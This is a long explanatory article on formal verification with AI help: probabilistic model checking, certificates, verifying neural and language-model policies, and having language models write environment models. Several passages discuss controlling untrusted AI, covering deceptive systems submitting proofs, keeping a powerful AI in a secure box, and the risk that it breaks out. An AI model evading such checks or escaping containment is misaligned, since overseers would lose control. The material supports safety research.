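# Using AI systems to build formal models, abstractions and safety certificates

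## Models, policies, certificates and checkers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Unlike a test, which tries only some of the things a system can do, a proof covers everything that a mathematical model of the system allows. For systems that act under uncertainty, such as a robot or a treatment-planning program, the result is usually a bound on a probability, such as a collision risk of at most 1%. Someone has to write the model, state the requirement in a formal language, shrink the model if it is too large to analyse, and find the proof. Traditionally, human specialists have written the models and requirements, and hand-built algorithms have found the proofs. Several research proposals now give parts of this work to AI systems, mainly large language models and trained neural networks, and use a small conventional program to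 accept or reject the output.

Probabilistic model checking is the branch of the field that deals with probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces it to the 1980s, when its main purpose was to prove randomised algorithms correct, and follows its later applications, from network protocols, airbags and pacemakers to robots. The basic vocabulary of probabilistic model checking is small, and one toy example can illustrate nearly all of it.

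### A robot near a staircase

A delivery robot starts in a corridor. When it drives off, it reaches its dock with probability 0.9 and ends up at the edge of a staircase with probability 0.1. From the edge, it returns to the corridor with probability 0.8 and falls with probability 0.2. Docking and falling both end the trip.

This description is a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states (here corridor, edge, dock and fallen) and, for each state, a fixed probability of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state, so a robot that has already been to the edge three times has the same chance of going there next as one in the same state that has just set out.

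The number a safety engineer wants from the chain is a reachability probability, the probability of ever entering a given set of states, however long that takes. Here the set contains only "fallen". Write c for the probability of an eventual fall from the corridor and e for the same probability from the edge. Each is the average of the values one step later, weighted by the transition probabilities, with 0 for the dock and 1 for fallen:

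```
c = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × e
e = 0.8 × c + 0.2 × 1
```

Substituting the second equation into the first gives c = 0.08c + 0.02, so c is 0.02/0.92, or about 0.0217, and e is ten times that, about 0.217. The quick estimate, 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, is a little too low because it leaves out the robots that return from the edge and then run the same risk again.

### Actions, policies and specifications

Unlike a Markov chain, a Markov decision process (MDP) can represent decisions. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, a function that assigns to each state and available action a probability distribution over next states, and a set of labels that mark the states of interest. An MDP can serve as an environment model, which describes how a system's surroundings respond to its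 actions.

Suppose the robot in the corridor can either drive or wait. In the PRISM language, which Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026), in *UMB*, describe as the de facto standard for such models, the whole thing takes a few lines:

```
mdp
module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 corridor, 1 edge, 2 dock, 3 fallen
  [drive]   s=0  -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=1);
  [wait]    s=0  -> 1.0:(s'=0);
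  [reverse] s=1  -> 0.8:(s'=0) + 0.2:(s'=3);
  [end]     s>=2 -> 1.0:(s'=s);
endmodule
label "fallen" = s=3;
```

Each command has an action name in brackets, then a condition on the current state, then the possible next states with their probabilities.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. It is now often a neural network that takes the state as input, computes a score for every action, and picks the action with the highest score. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain. The policy "always drive" gives the chain above, while "always wait" gives a chain in which the robot stays in the corridor forever and falls with probability 0.

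Whether that second policy is acceptable depends on the specification, the formal statement of what must hold, which is usually written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives two PCTL requirements for a robot that has to reach a goal without colliding. The first, P≤0.01(◊ collision), requires the probability of eventually colliding to be at most 1%. The second, P≥0.99(¬collision U goal), requires the robot to avoid collisions until it reaches the goal with probability at least 99%. A robot that never moves satisfies the first but not the second. The choice of requirement also determines which policy is acceptable for the delivery robot. If the risk of falling must be at most 1%, waiting passes and driving fails, with a risk of 2.17%. If the robot must reach the dock without a fall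 with probability at least 97%, driving passes at 97.8% and waiting fails because its probability of reaching the dock is zero.

### A certificate of two numbers

Now somebody claims that the driving robot falls with probability at most 0.022. One could solve the equations again. One could also ask for evidence that is easier to check than to find, and a certificate is evidence of that sort. For a claim like this it consists of one number per state: 0.022 for the corridor and 0.22 for the edge, with 0 for the dock and 1 for fallen. The checker, the program that accepts or rejects certificates, turns the two equations into inequalities and does the sums:

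```
corridor:  0.1 × 0.22        = 0.022    at most 0.022   holds
edge:      0.8 × 0.022 + 0.2 = 0.2176   at most 0.22    holds
```

Both hold, so the checker accepts. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) proves that this state-by-state test is enough for any finite MDP, since the true probabilities are the smallest numbers that pass it. The two sides of the corridor line are exactly equal, so a rounding error in the last digit could make the check fail, which is one reason to do the arithmetic in exact fractions.

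A claimant who wants to show that the robot meets a stricter limit of 1% might submit 0.01 for the corridor and 0.22 for the edge. The corridor line fails, because 0.1 × 0.22 is 0.022, which is more than 0.01. If the claimant lowers the edge number to 0.1, the corridor line holds but the edge line fails, because 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 is 0.208, which is more than 0.1. No edge number will work, because the true risk from the corridor is 0.0217 and a valid certificate cannot go below it.

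However, a rejected claim may still be true. The checker rejects the pair 0.022 and 0.5 because 0.1 × 0.5 exceeds 0.022, even though both numbers are true upper bounds. It always accepts the pair 1 and 1, although those bounds are useless. The checker needs to be sound, which means that it never accepts a false claim about the model it works on. A sound checker may still reject true claims, and it cannot distinguish a useful bound from an empty one.

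The arithmetic is the same whether an equation solver computed the numbers or a language model guessed them. If a guess is bad, the checker rejects it and another try is needed, but the guess cannot produce a false bound. The check is also useful when ordinary software produces the result. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites bugs observed in model checkers as the reason to return a certificate with each answer. When Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to the model checker Storm, the checks exposed mistakes in their own new code.

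The same two numbers also bound the risk for policies other than "always drive". To confirm this, the checker tests every available action. Waiting adds one inequality, 0.022 ≤ 0.022, which holds. So no policy in this model, learned or otherwise, can raise the risk starting from the corridor above 2.2%.

The check doesn't establish whether the 0.1 is true of the robot. If the floor is wet and the real figure is 0.2, the risk of a fall is about 4.8%, but the certificate still passes because the inequalities contain only numbers from the model.

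### Verifying a trained policy

A policy network can have a great many weights, and proving things about them directly is hard. The standard workflow for finite models avoids this problem by treating the network as a lookup table. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool of the same name that starts in the initial state of a PRISM model and queries the network for an action. The tool looks up which states can follow that action, and with what probabilities, and adds them to a Markov chain. It repeats this in each new state until it finds no more. The model checker Storm then computes the probability in the specification over the whole chain, up to a small numerical error, rather than estimating it from sampled runs as simulation would. The PRISM language is named after another widely used model checker.

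A later paper with the same main title, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), applied the workflow to maintaining three bridges over 20 years. Each year a neural network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons decides which bridges to repair or replace within a shared budget. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 50.9 million transitions, while the chain produced by the trained policy has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. The tool took 51 seconds to build this chain and calculate a 3.55% probability that some bridge fails. The best possible policy would reduce that probability to zero, so the calculation exposed a weakness in the training. This finding applies only to the model, since Gross made up most of the deterioration rates for the demonstration. A certificate for the 3.55% would be a list of 27,856 numbers, and checking it would take roughly one multiplication per transition.

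The workflow doesn't depend on the network's internals, so the policy can be anything that returns an action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extends it to policies that pick actions at random. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) replaces the network with small open language models, using a tool that writes each state as a prompt and parses the reply into an action. On a slippery 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice, four of the five models fell in with probability 0.96 or more, against 0.18 for a conventionally trained policy. The fifth never fell in, but its chain had only four states, too few to contain a route to a goal six moves away, so like the waiting robot it could never reach the goal.

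A language model can also write the policy instead of acting as it. In the weight-programming experiments, Gross had two language models write every weight of small networks as plain numbers, and Storm checked the networks. All 18 runs on the basic tasks reached the best achievable probability. A harder requirement was that a taxi complete two jobs and never carry a passenger on less than four units of fuel. In one run, a round of repairs raised the share of states where the network chose an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement from 1 to 0. Storm's check revealed the failure, which the accuracy figure did not show, and one more edit fixed it.

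When a network picks an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order. The result therefore holds for the network together with this rule, and it applies to a deployed system only if that system handles unavailable actions the same way.

### Size, and the need for a written model

The number of states grows quickly as a model gains variables. In the bridge model, a state combines three condition ratings from 0 to 9, a budget from 0 to 10, two calendar variables and a start flag, which makes about 1.85 million combinations before the tool discards those that cannot occur. A fourth bridge would multiply the combinations by ten and the number of joint repair decisions by four. Building only the policy's own chain makes it possible to check larger models, but that chain can also become too large. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, Gross and colleagues found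 that an obstacle-avoidance task on a 10 × 10 grid, with 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, was too large for Storm. With a trained policy, the transitions fell to 29 million and the check finished. On a 12 × 12 grid, even the policy's chain was too large, with almost three million states. A bigger machine would extend the limit by a few rows of the grid.

When the policy is a language model, the time per query is a separate limit. In the 2025 experiments, querying one of the small reasoning models on all 17 states of the ice grid took more than four hours.

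Whether a model can be analysed depends on its regularity as well as its size. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with more than ten billion states per model. This was feasible because the protocol is highly regular, and a symbolic data structure can store a regular model without listing its states. Volk and colleagues give the example of a children's board game, where a diagram of 946 nodes replaces a list of 44,954 transitions. A neural network's choices may not be regular, and according to Andriushchenko and colleagues, tools now very often list states and transitions one by one in memory.

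The other remedy is abstraction, which replaces a model with a smaller one whose results have a stated relation to those of the original. Suppose the robot's corridor consists of 100 floor tiles. If every tile leads to the dock and the edge with the same probabilities, one "corridor" state can replace all 100 without changing the risk of a fall. Storm can find such exact reductions automatically, and Volk and colleagues cut the number of states for the board game by 95%. If the chance of reaching the edge instead varies between 0.05 and 0.1 from tile to tile, a single state with a chance of 0.1 gives an upper bound on the risk rather than its exact value, which is often enough for a safety claim.

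The second limit is that the workflow starts from a model somebody has already written, which more memory and better abstractions do not change. In Gross and colleagues' work, an expert supplies both the MDP and the specification. The rules of a board game determine every probability, but there is no rule book for a robot in a building. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) observes that most verification methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, while real systems face disturbances and changing conditions. The model's state must also include everything that affects the next decision. COOL-MC requires memoryless policies, whose action depends only on the current state, so a language-model agent that acts on a long conversation meets this requirement only if the state includes the conversation. The survey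 lists such history-dependent policies, and the transformer networks behind language models, among the open problems.

The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted claim to be true of the real system. For the 3.55% figure in the bridge study, it includes the deterioration rates, the PRISM file, the label that defines failure, the PCTL formula, the code that queries the network and builds the chain, and Storm with its numerical libraries. A certificate would let a much simpler program replace Storm on that list, but the other items would still have to be right.

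## Deciding what the AI may write and what must be trusted

Programmers used simple checks on untrusted results long before language models produced any. *Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns a certificate, or witness, with every output to show that no bug has corrupted that particular output.

Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. Multiplication confirms that 21 divides both numbers (51 × 21 = 1071 and 22 × 21 = 462), but a larger common divisor might still exist. To rule this out, the extended version of Euclid's algorithm also returns two integers, 7 and −3, for which 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071 = 21. Any number that divides both 462 and 1071 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21.

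Some questions need a different kind of witness for each answer. In the lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn gives the example of whether two colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no link joins two points of the same colour. The witness for "yes" is the colouring, and the witness for "no" is a closed loop with an odd number of links, around which two colours cannot alternate. In another talk, Mehlhorn sets three conditions: a valid witness exists exactly when the answer is correct, the argument from witness to answer is elementary, and the check itself is trivial. The two-number certificate for the delivery robot easily meets the third condition but does less well on the second, because the step from valid numbers to a true bound relies on a theorem about Markov decision processes, which must also be correct.

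A witness of this sort covers only one answer to one input, while proof-carrying code covers every run of a program. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes it as software that carries a formal proof that executing it will satisfy certain specifications. George Necula proposed the idea in a 1998 thesis, and the original applications proved modest properties such as type safety, which rules out treating one kind of data as another.

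### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

Tegmark and Omohundro want to use proof-carrying code to control AI systems far more capable than people. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and that a proof can be easy to check even when it is hard to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, whereas a checker for the Metamath proof language can be written in 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People can therefore validate a proof whether or not the AI that wrote it shares its makers' aims.

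Tegmark and Omohundro split the work into four jobs: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. AI would do most of this, but humans would remain responsible for the specification, with AI helping them include every property they want. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Instead, an AI would turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. COOL-MC, by contrast, leaves the network in place and tabulates its choices on a finite model. Tegmark and Omohundro would also build hardware that runs only code with a valid proof.

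The claim about alignment holds for the proof, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof even if a deceptive system submits it. The claim does not hold for help with the specification. If the assistant leaves out a property that people care about, the code can violate that property while every proof remains valid. Some properties also depend on the world outside the software. A statement that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials is mostly about the computer. But Tegmark and Omohundro also want biochemical design systems to prove that their designs are safe for humans, which requires a formal description of what a molecule does in a body.

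### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes that description a separate component. It defines a family of approaches with three parts: a world model, which is its name for an environment model; a safety specification; and a verifier that provides an auditable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Without a world model, the paper points out, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not whether those outputs lead to harm.

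For each part, they rank the ways of obtaining it by how much safety each way would provide if it worked. World models are ranked from 0 to 5. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, though machine learning may have helped to generate them. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no model and instead requires safety in every possible world.

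Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft and car controllers, where they know or control the operating conditions. For more complicated environments, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, meaning code that includes random choices. They place the result at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it, and expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. Another option is to learn a distribution over possible models from data, so that the guarantee reflects uncertainty about which model is right. Where a system deals with people, the model can list possible human behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must then establish safety for each one. The delivery robot's certificate covered the choice between driving and waiting in the same way.

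Dalrymple and colleagues also show how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. Suppose a policy is proven safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is 100, this lower bound is about 90.5%. A correct proof about the model would therefore not be enough to show that the real risk is below 1%.

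The scale for specifications similarly runs from no specification to a complete formal account of everything people might want. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3, and specifications that an AI assembles from human-audited parts are at level 5. AI systems could also criticise a proposed specification or find cases where two candidates conflict.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, and most of the lower levels are forms of testing. They ask for at least level 8, at which a finite run of tests comes with a formula for how much remains uncovered. Level 9 provides a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs because people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. As a further safeguard, they suggest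 that the AI searching for proofs should interact only with a theorem prover and learn nothing beyond mathematics and computer science, which would limit its ability to do harm by other means.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make them more accurate.

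### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put £59 million into a programme to build such a system. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, was its first director. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper" with three AI components, all built on the most capable general-purpose models. The first would help build the world model and the specifications. The second would search for proofs of probabilistic bounds and produce certificates for a formally verified checker. The third would adapt a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify. Teams of humans would audit the world models, which Dalrymple described as the root of trust for the system's certification.

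ARIA's funding call *Safeguarded AI* (April 2025) also divided the work by capability. AI systems of at most human level would help experts write the world models and specifications. A much more advanced system, unsafe to deploy directly, would stay in a secure box and produce only solutions and certificates. This keeps the strongest and least trusted AI away from the world models and specifications, which no program can fully check. The design also depends on the box being secure, because a proof checker protects people from false claims but doesn't stop an AI from breaking out of the computer it runs on.

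The call set aside £18 million for a single non-profit to develop the machine learning for all this, including a backup policy to take over whenever verification failed. Applications closed on 1 October 2025, but ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published that November, Dalrymple recalled thinking it more likely than not that no team would be selected. Frontier models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without a dedicated team.

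Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the first version was meant to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a gatekeeper. Ammann gives the pace of AI progress as the reason for moving the £18 million into tooling. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. According to the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA dropped a planned funding round for applications that control physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The page adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

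Ammann cites a precedent from cybersecurity, a US defence programme in which formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems such as a helicopter. The obstacle was the human effort of writing proofs, which grew steeply with the size of the software. ARIA's toolkit would give that work to fleets of AI agents. Each agent would explore possible proofs on its own copy of a shared database, which could reject any new entry that lacked a valid proof. For systems with neural controllers, where a conventional proof may be infeasible, the agents would train certificates instead. AI would do the searching "while the checker stays small and trusted".

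Some of Ammann's other aims make it harder to keep the checker small. Checking should run in parallel, and adding a fact should not require re-checking the whole database. But a bug in the software that decides which old results still hold after a change can let a false result through. That software is therefore also part of the trusted base, unless a simple checker verifies the complete proof at the end.

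Ammann is also more cautious about alignment than Tegmark and Omohundro. The programme assumes that AI agents can help without being blindly trusted, but one of her open questions is how much of that help depends on the agents being aligned and reliable. The two positions are compatible because the agents are also meant to help write models and specifications, which she expects to require the most trust.

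### An AI that writes the policy

In the weight-programming experiments, a language model wrote the policy and Storm checked it. Gross supplied the PRISM code, the requirement and the shape of the network. Writing the weights directly is feasible because small networks can express exact rules. The function relu(z), a standard operation in neural networks, is the larger of z and 0. If a taxi's fuel comes in whole units, relu(fuel − 3) − relu(fuel − 4) equals 1 when the taxi has at least four units and 0 otherwise. Further neurons can combine several such tests into a rule for choosing an action.

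The language model also listed 5 to 20 states with the action it intended in each, and a program ran the network on them to catch mistakes before Storm started. Of 95 answers, 40 had weights of the wrong shape, nearly always because a matrix that should have had 32 rows had one or two too many or too few. When Storm found that a policy did not meet the requirement, the language model received the computed probability, a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated run, and edited the weights again. The feedback did not show which decisions caused the failure.

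Storm's result applies only to the model it is given. The language models had written six networks for a taxi with two jobs, and all six completed both jobs with probability 1. When Gross checked the same networks on a model with three jobs, four still succeeded with probability 1, but the other two succeeded with probability 0. Those two failed after the second job, a stage the original requirement did not cover.

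*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) deals with such changes by verifying again before every run. A language model writes a list of readable rules for a whole family of environments, such as grid worlds with different maps for a robot to navigate. A rule can permit several moves, so the model checker PRISM computes the worst case over everything the rules permit. An estimate of that worst case is enough while the language model is still revising its rules. Before deployment, PRISM computes lower and upper bounds on it, and the system accepts the rules only if the less favourable bound meets the requirement.

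In one example, a stored list reached a worst case of 0.793 on a new map, below the required 0.8. The system rejected it and had the language model write another, which reached 0.822. Across the grid worlds, the rule lists passed on about 90% of the maps held back for testing, while learned decision trees and conventionally trained policies passed on at most 77%. Checking a stored list was 15 to 103 times faster than computing a new policy for the map. If no list passes, even after the language model tries writing a new one, the system postpones the run by default. The guarantee still depends on the general model of the family and on the system correctly observing the details of the new environment.

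### Models that prove their own answers

In the arrangements so far, the proof or the verdict comes from a separate step. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to give an answer and then defend it. The defence is an interactive proof, in which a verifier puts a series of questions to the model and finally accepts or rejects. People write the verifier by hand for one particular task and prove that it has two properties:

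- **Completeness:** some honest prover can always convince the verifier of the correct answer.
- **Soundness:** no prover, whatever its computing power, can convince the verifier of a wrong answer with probability greater than s, the soundness error.

Both properties hold for every input. The trained model has a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over a given distribution of inputs. Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if, with probability at least β, it produces an answer and convinces the verifier of it. Such a model answers correctly with probability at least β − s, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. If β is 0.95 and s is 0.01, the model answers correctly with probability at least 0.94. More usefully, a user can run the verifier on a single answer, whereas an average accuracy score doesn't show whether that answer is correct.

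When the verifier rejects an answer, Amit and colleagues suggest generating another or finding a better model. If the verifier relies on randomness, each new attempt is another opportunity for a wrong answer to be accepted. With s = 0.01, a model that is always wrong could have up to a 63% chance of getting an answer accepted within 100 independent attempts. Questioning the model several times about each answer, and accepting only if it passes every time, makes s very small. The arithmetic check on the delivery robot's certificate involves no randomness, so the number of attempts does not matter there.

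Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train a self-proving model. One has it imitate transcripts of conversations that the verifier accepted, and the other rewards it whenever the verifier accepts. In an earlier version of the paper, they report training a transformer to compute greatest common divisors and prove each answer correct. A greatest common divisor is precisely defined, but the risk that a robot will fall down the stairs is precisely defined only after somebody has written a model of the robot and the staircase. A self-proving model for safety claims would therefore need the same environment model as the other approaches.

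### What remains in the trusted base

The table compares the arrangements by what the AI writes and what people still have to trust.

| What the AI writes | Example | What accepts or rejects it | What remains in the trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the certificate | Trained certificates in Ammann's plan | A small checker | Environment model, specification, the link between the certified policy and the deployed one, the theorem behind the certificate, the checker |
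| Code and its proof | Tegmark and Omohundro | A proof checker | Specification, the formal meaning of the programming language, the hardware, the proof checker, and a world model for any claim about physical effects |
| The weights of a policy network | Gross | Storm | PRISM model, PCTL requirement, the rule for unavailable actions, COOL-MC, Storm and its numerical accuracy |
| A reusable list of rules | Arya and colleagues | PRISM, with two-sided bounds | Model of the whole family, the observed details of each new environment, the requirements, the translation of rules into PRISM code, PRISM |
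| The environment model as well | Dalrymple and colleagues; the first ARIA plan | Human auditors for the model, a verifier for the rest | The AI-written model and its audit, the specification, the verifier |
| An answer and its defence | Amit and colleagues | A hand-written verifier | The definition of a right answer, the proof that the verifier is sound, its code, random choices that the model cannot predict, and an environment model for any safety claim |

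An AI-written environment model differs from the other outputs in the table because the checker takes it as given. Suppose an AI writes both the model and the certificate for the delivery robot, and the model puts the chance of ending up at the edge of the staircase at 0.01 instead of 0.1. The certificate gives 0.003 for the corridor and 0.21 for the edge. Both lines hold, because 0.01 × 0.21 = 0.0021 is below 0.003, and 0.8 × 0.003 + 0.2 = 0.2024 is below 0.21. The checker correctly accepts a risk of at most 0.3%, which is within the 1% limit, but the actual robot falls in 2.17% of its trips.

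## Having a language model write the environment model

An AI-written environment model has to be scrutinized while a language model drafts it and people revise it, before the certificate is produced. There is little research on this step. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*, reviewed 34 articles published between 2022 and April 2026 and found only one that generates Markov decision processes for a model checker. Most of the other evidence comes from automated planning, software verification and training agents in simulated environments.

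### Gathering sources and setting the scope

For the delivery robot, the sources might be a floor plan, the manual, the controller's code and logs of past trips. Suppose they show, in more detail than the earlier example, that the floor is wet on one trip in five and stays wet for the whole trip. When the robot drives off, it ends up at the edge of the staircase with probability 0.05 on a dry floor and 0.3 on a wet one. When it reverses away from the edge, it falls with probability 0.1 on a dry floor and 0.6 on a wet one.

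Sources usually leave out some details, so *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) has one language-model agent search the web for them before a second agent starts to write. This makes the draft more complete, but it can also add a figure from a web page about a different robot, which readers can't tell apart from a measured one. Noting the source beside every number helps prevent this.

A model also has to leave some details out, and the language model needs instructions about which ones. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 11 real computer systems, gives each task a list of what the model must include and a list of what it must leave out. One of the systems is a spinlock, which lets one program thread at a time use a resource while the others keep retrying. Its model must include locking, unlocking and retrying, and must leave out details such as debugging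 output. For the robot, the wet floor would go on the first list and the contents of the parcels on the second.

### Choosing a target language

PRISM suits the robot because the requirement concerns a probability, and both PRISM and Storm can read the file. JANI, an interchange format, can express the same kind of model but is meant more for exchange between programs than for human readers. In PRISM, the fuller description of the robot becomes:

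```
mdp
module robot
  s   : [0..4] init 0;  // 0 start, 1 corridor, 2 edge, 3 dock, 4 fallen
  wet : bool init false;
  [leave]   s=0        -> 0.8:(s'=1) + 0.2:(s'=1)&(wet'=true);
  [drive]   s=1 & !wet -> 0.95:(s'=3) + 0.05:(s'=2);
  [drive]   s=1 & wet  -> 0.7:(s'=3) + 0.3:(s'=2);
  [reverse] s=2 & !wet -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=4);
  [reverse] s=2 & wet  -> 0.4:(s'=1) + 0.6:(s'=4);
  [end]     s>=3       -> 1.0:(s'=s);
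endmodule
label "fallen" = s=4;
```

Solving the equations for each kind of floor gives a risk of about 0.5% on a dry trip and 20.5% on a wet one, or 4.5% overall.

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action, and its effects. Many fast planners accept it, so it suits questions such as whether a robot can deliver all its parcels and in what order. Standard PDDL cannot express probabilities. Some extensions can, but Saccon, De Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications*, consider the extensions too limited for complex robotic environments.

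TLA+ is the usual choice for concurrent systems, in which several components act at once. A TLA+ model consists of indivisible steps, and the TLC checker tries every order in which they can occur. That would help with a fleet of robots sharing one lift, where the danger comes from events happening in an unlucky order. TLA+ doesn't assign probabilities to those orders.

Ordinary code can describe almost anything, including continuous physics, and a policy can train inside the resulting simulator. But running the simulator covers only some of the possible trips. The Storm tutorial by Volk and colleagues shows an intermediate approach: the modeller writes Python functions for the available actions and their outcomes, and a library enumerates the states. The modeller must keep the number of states finite and define when two states count as equal. If a generated definition ignored the wet floor,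 the library would merge the wet corridor with the dry one without reporting an error.

A language model's familiarity with the formal language also matters. Cheng and colleagues found that language models handled TLA+ better than the less common languages Alloy and PAT, though some mistakenly used Python syntax even in TLA+.

### Drafting, repairing and reviewing

Eight of the articles in Newcomb and Ochoa's review favour an intermediate step between the prose description and the finished model. Saccon and colleagues, whose study is the one that generates MDPs, use the logic language Prolog for this step. The language model writes the starting state and fixed facts, then the actions, then the rewards, with its earlier output as input at each stage. An ordinary program then computes every reachable state, attaches the probabilities and writes a PRISM file for Storm. A human operator checks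 and corrects the Prolog rules, which is much easier than checking the states, which numbered 2,027 in the largest example.

Another advantage of an ordinary translator is that people can prove it correct once and reuse it. *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (2026) gives such a proof for a translation from formal descriptions of who sends what to whom in a communication protocol into PRISM. With a translator like this, a language model could introduce errors only into the description.

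Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, spell out a typical repair loop. The language model writes a PDDL problem, a file that lists the objects, starting facts and goal of a planning task. The draft then goes through these checks:

1. A parser checks the syntax.
2. A second program checks that every name, type and number of arguments fits the given rules of the planning domain.
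3. A planner looks for a plan, and a validator confirms any plan it finds.
4. A language model acting as critic compares the file with the description and lists discrepancies.

Any failure goes back to the language model together with its last draft and a request for the smallest edits that would fix it. The loop stops when all the checks pass, the draft no longer changes, or the feedback contains nothing to act on, and after three attempts at most.

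The next step is to simulate the model. Volk and colleagues recommend running a new model and looking at a diagram of its states before checking any property. Hu and colleagues automate part of this step with two testing agents. One writes unit tests for the rules, and the other exposes unreachable goals and inconsistent updates by trying to carry out tasks in the generated environment.

People doing the final review need to see where each part of the model came from. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a method by Jha and colleagues in which the language model writes a program, a formal model of that program, and an explicit map between the parts of the two. A reader can follow the map item by item.

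### Parsing, running and having the right meaning

*An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) calls a draft parsable if it obeys the grammar of the language, solvable if a planner can process it, and equivalent if it matches a reference in structure and meaning. The robot's file would not parse if it lacked a semicolon. If it had no route to the dock, it would parse, but the robot could never finish its job. If it had 0.03 in place of 0.3, it would parse and run but describe the robot incorrectly.

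In the benchmark *Planetarium* (2024), GPT-4o wrote PDDL that looked valid in 94.4% of cases but was correct in only 24.8%.

Tools and feedback have since narrowed the gap without closing it. *Text2World* (2025) tests whether language models can write whole planning domains, including the rules for each action, and found even the best model limited. Hu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini on the benchmark's 103 domains. With a single prompt, 45.5% of the drafts were executable, compared with 93.1% with the full team of agents. Preconditions and effects improved less. Their F1 scores, which fall when a draft omits items from the reference or adds others, rose from 33.9 to 63.7 out of 100 for preconditions and from 34.9 to 68.2 for effects. These errors matter for safety because an extra precondition can rule out a dangerous event that is possible in the real world.

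Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model on runs that had passed their tests. This mostly taught the model to write files that run. The share of executable drafts rose from 27.7% to 44.6%, but the score for preconditions rose only from 16.4 to 17.4.

Rosa and colleagues compared drafts that had passed their whole repair loop with reference files and again found large gaps, especially for tasks with time and numerical quantities. They ran their main experiments on GPT-4.1-mini, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. A mismatch with the reference isn't always an error, since two files can describe the same task differently. For a few domains, an equivalence test can tell whether a mismatch is an error, but it needs a correct reference file, which people who need a new model don't have.

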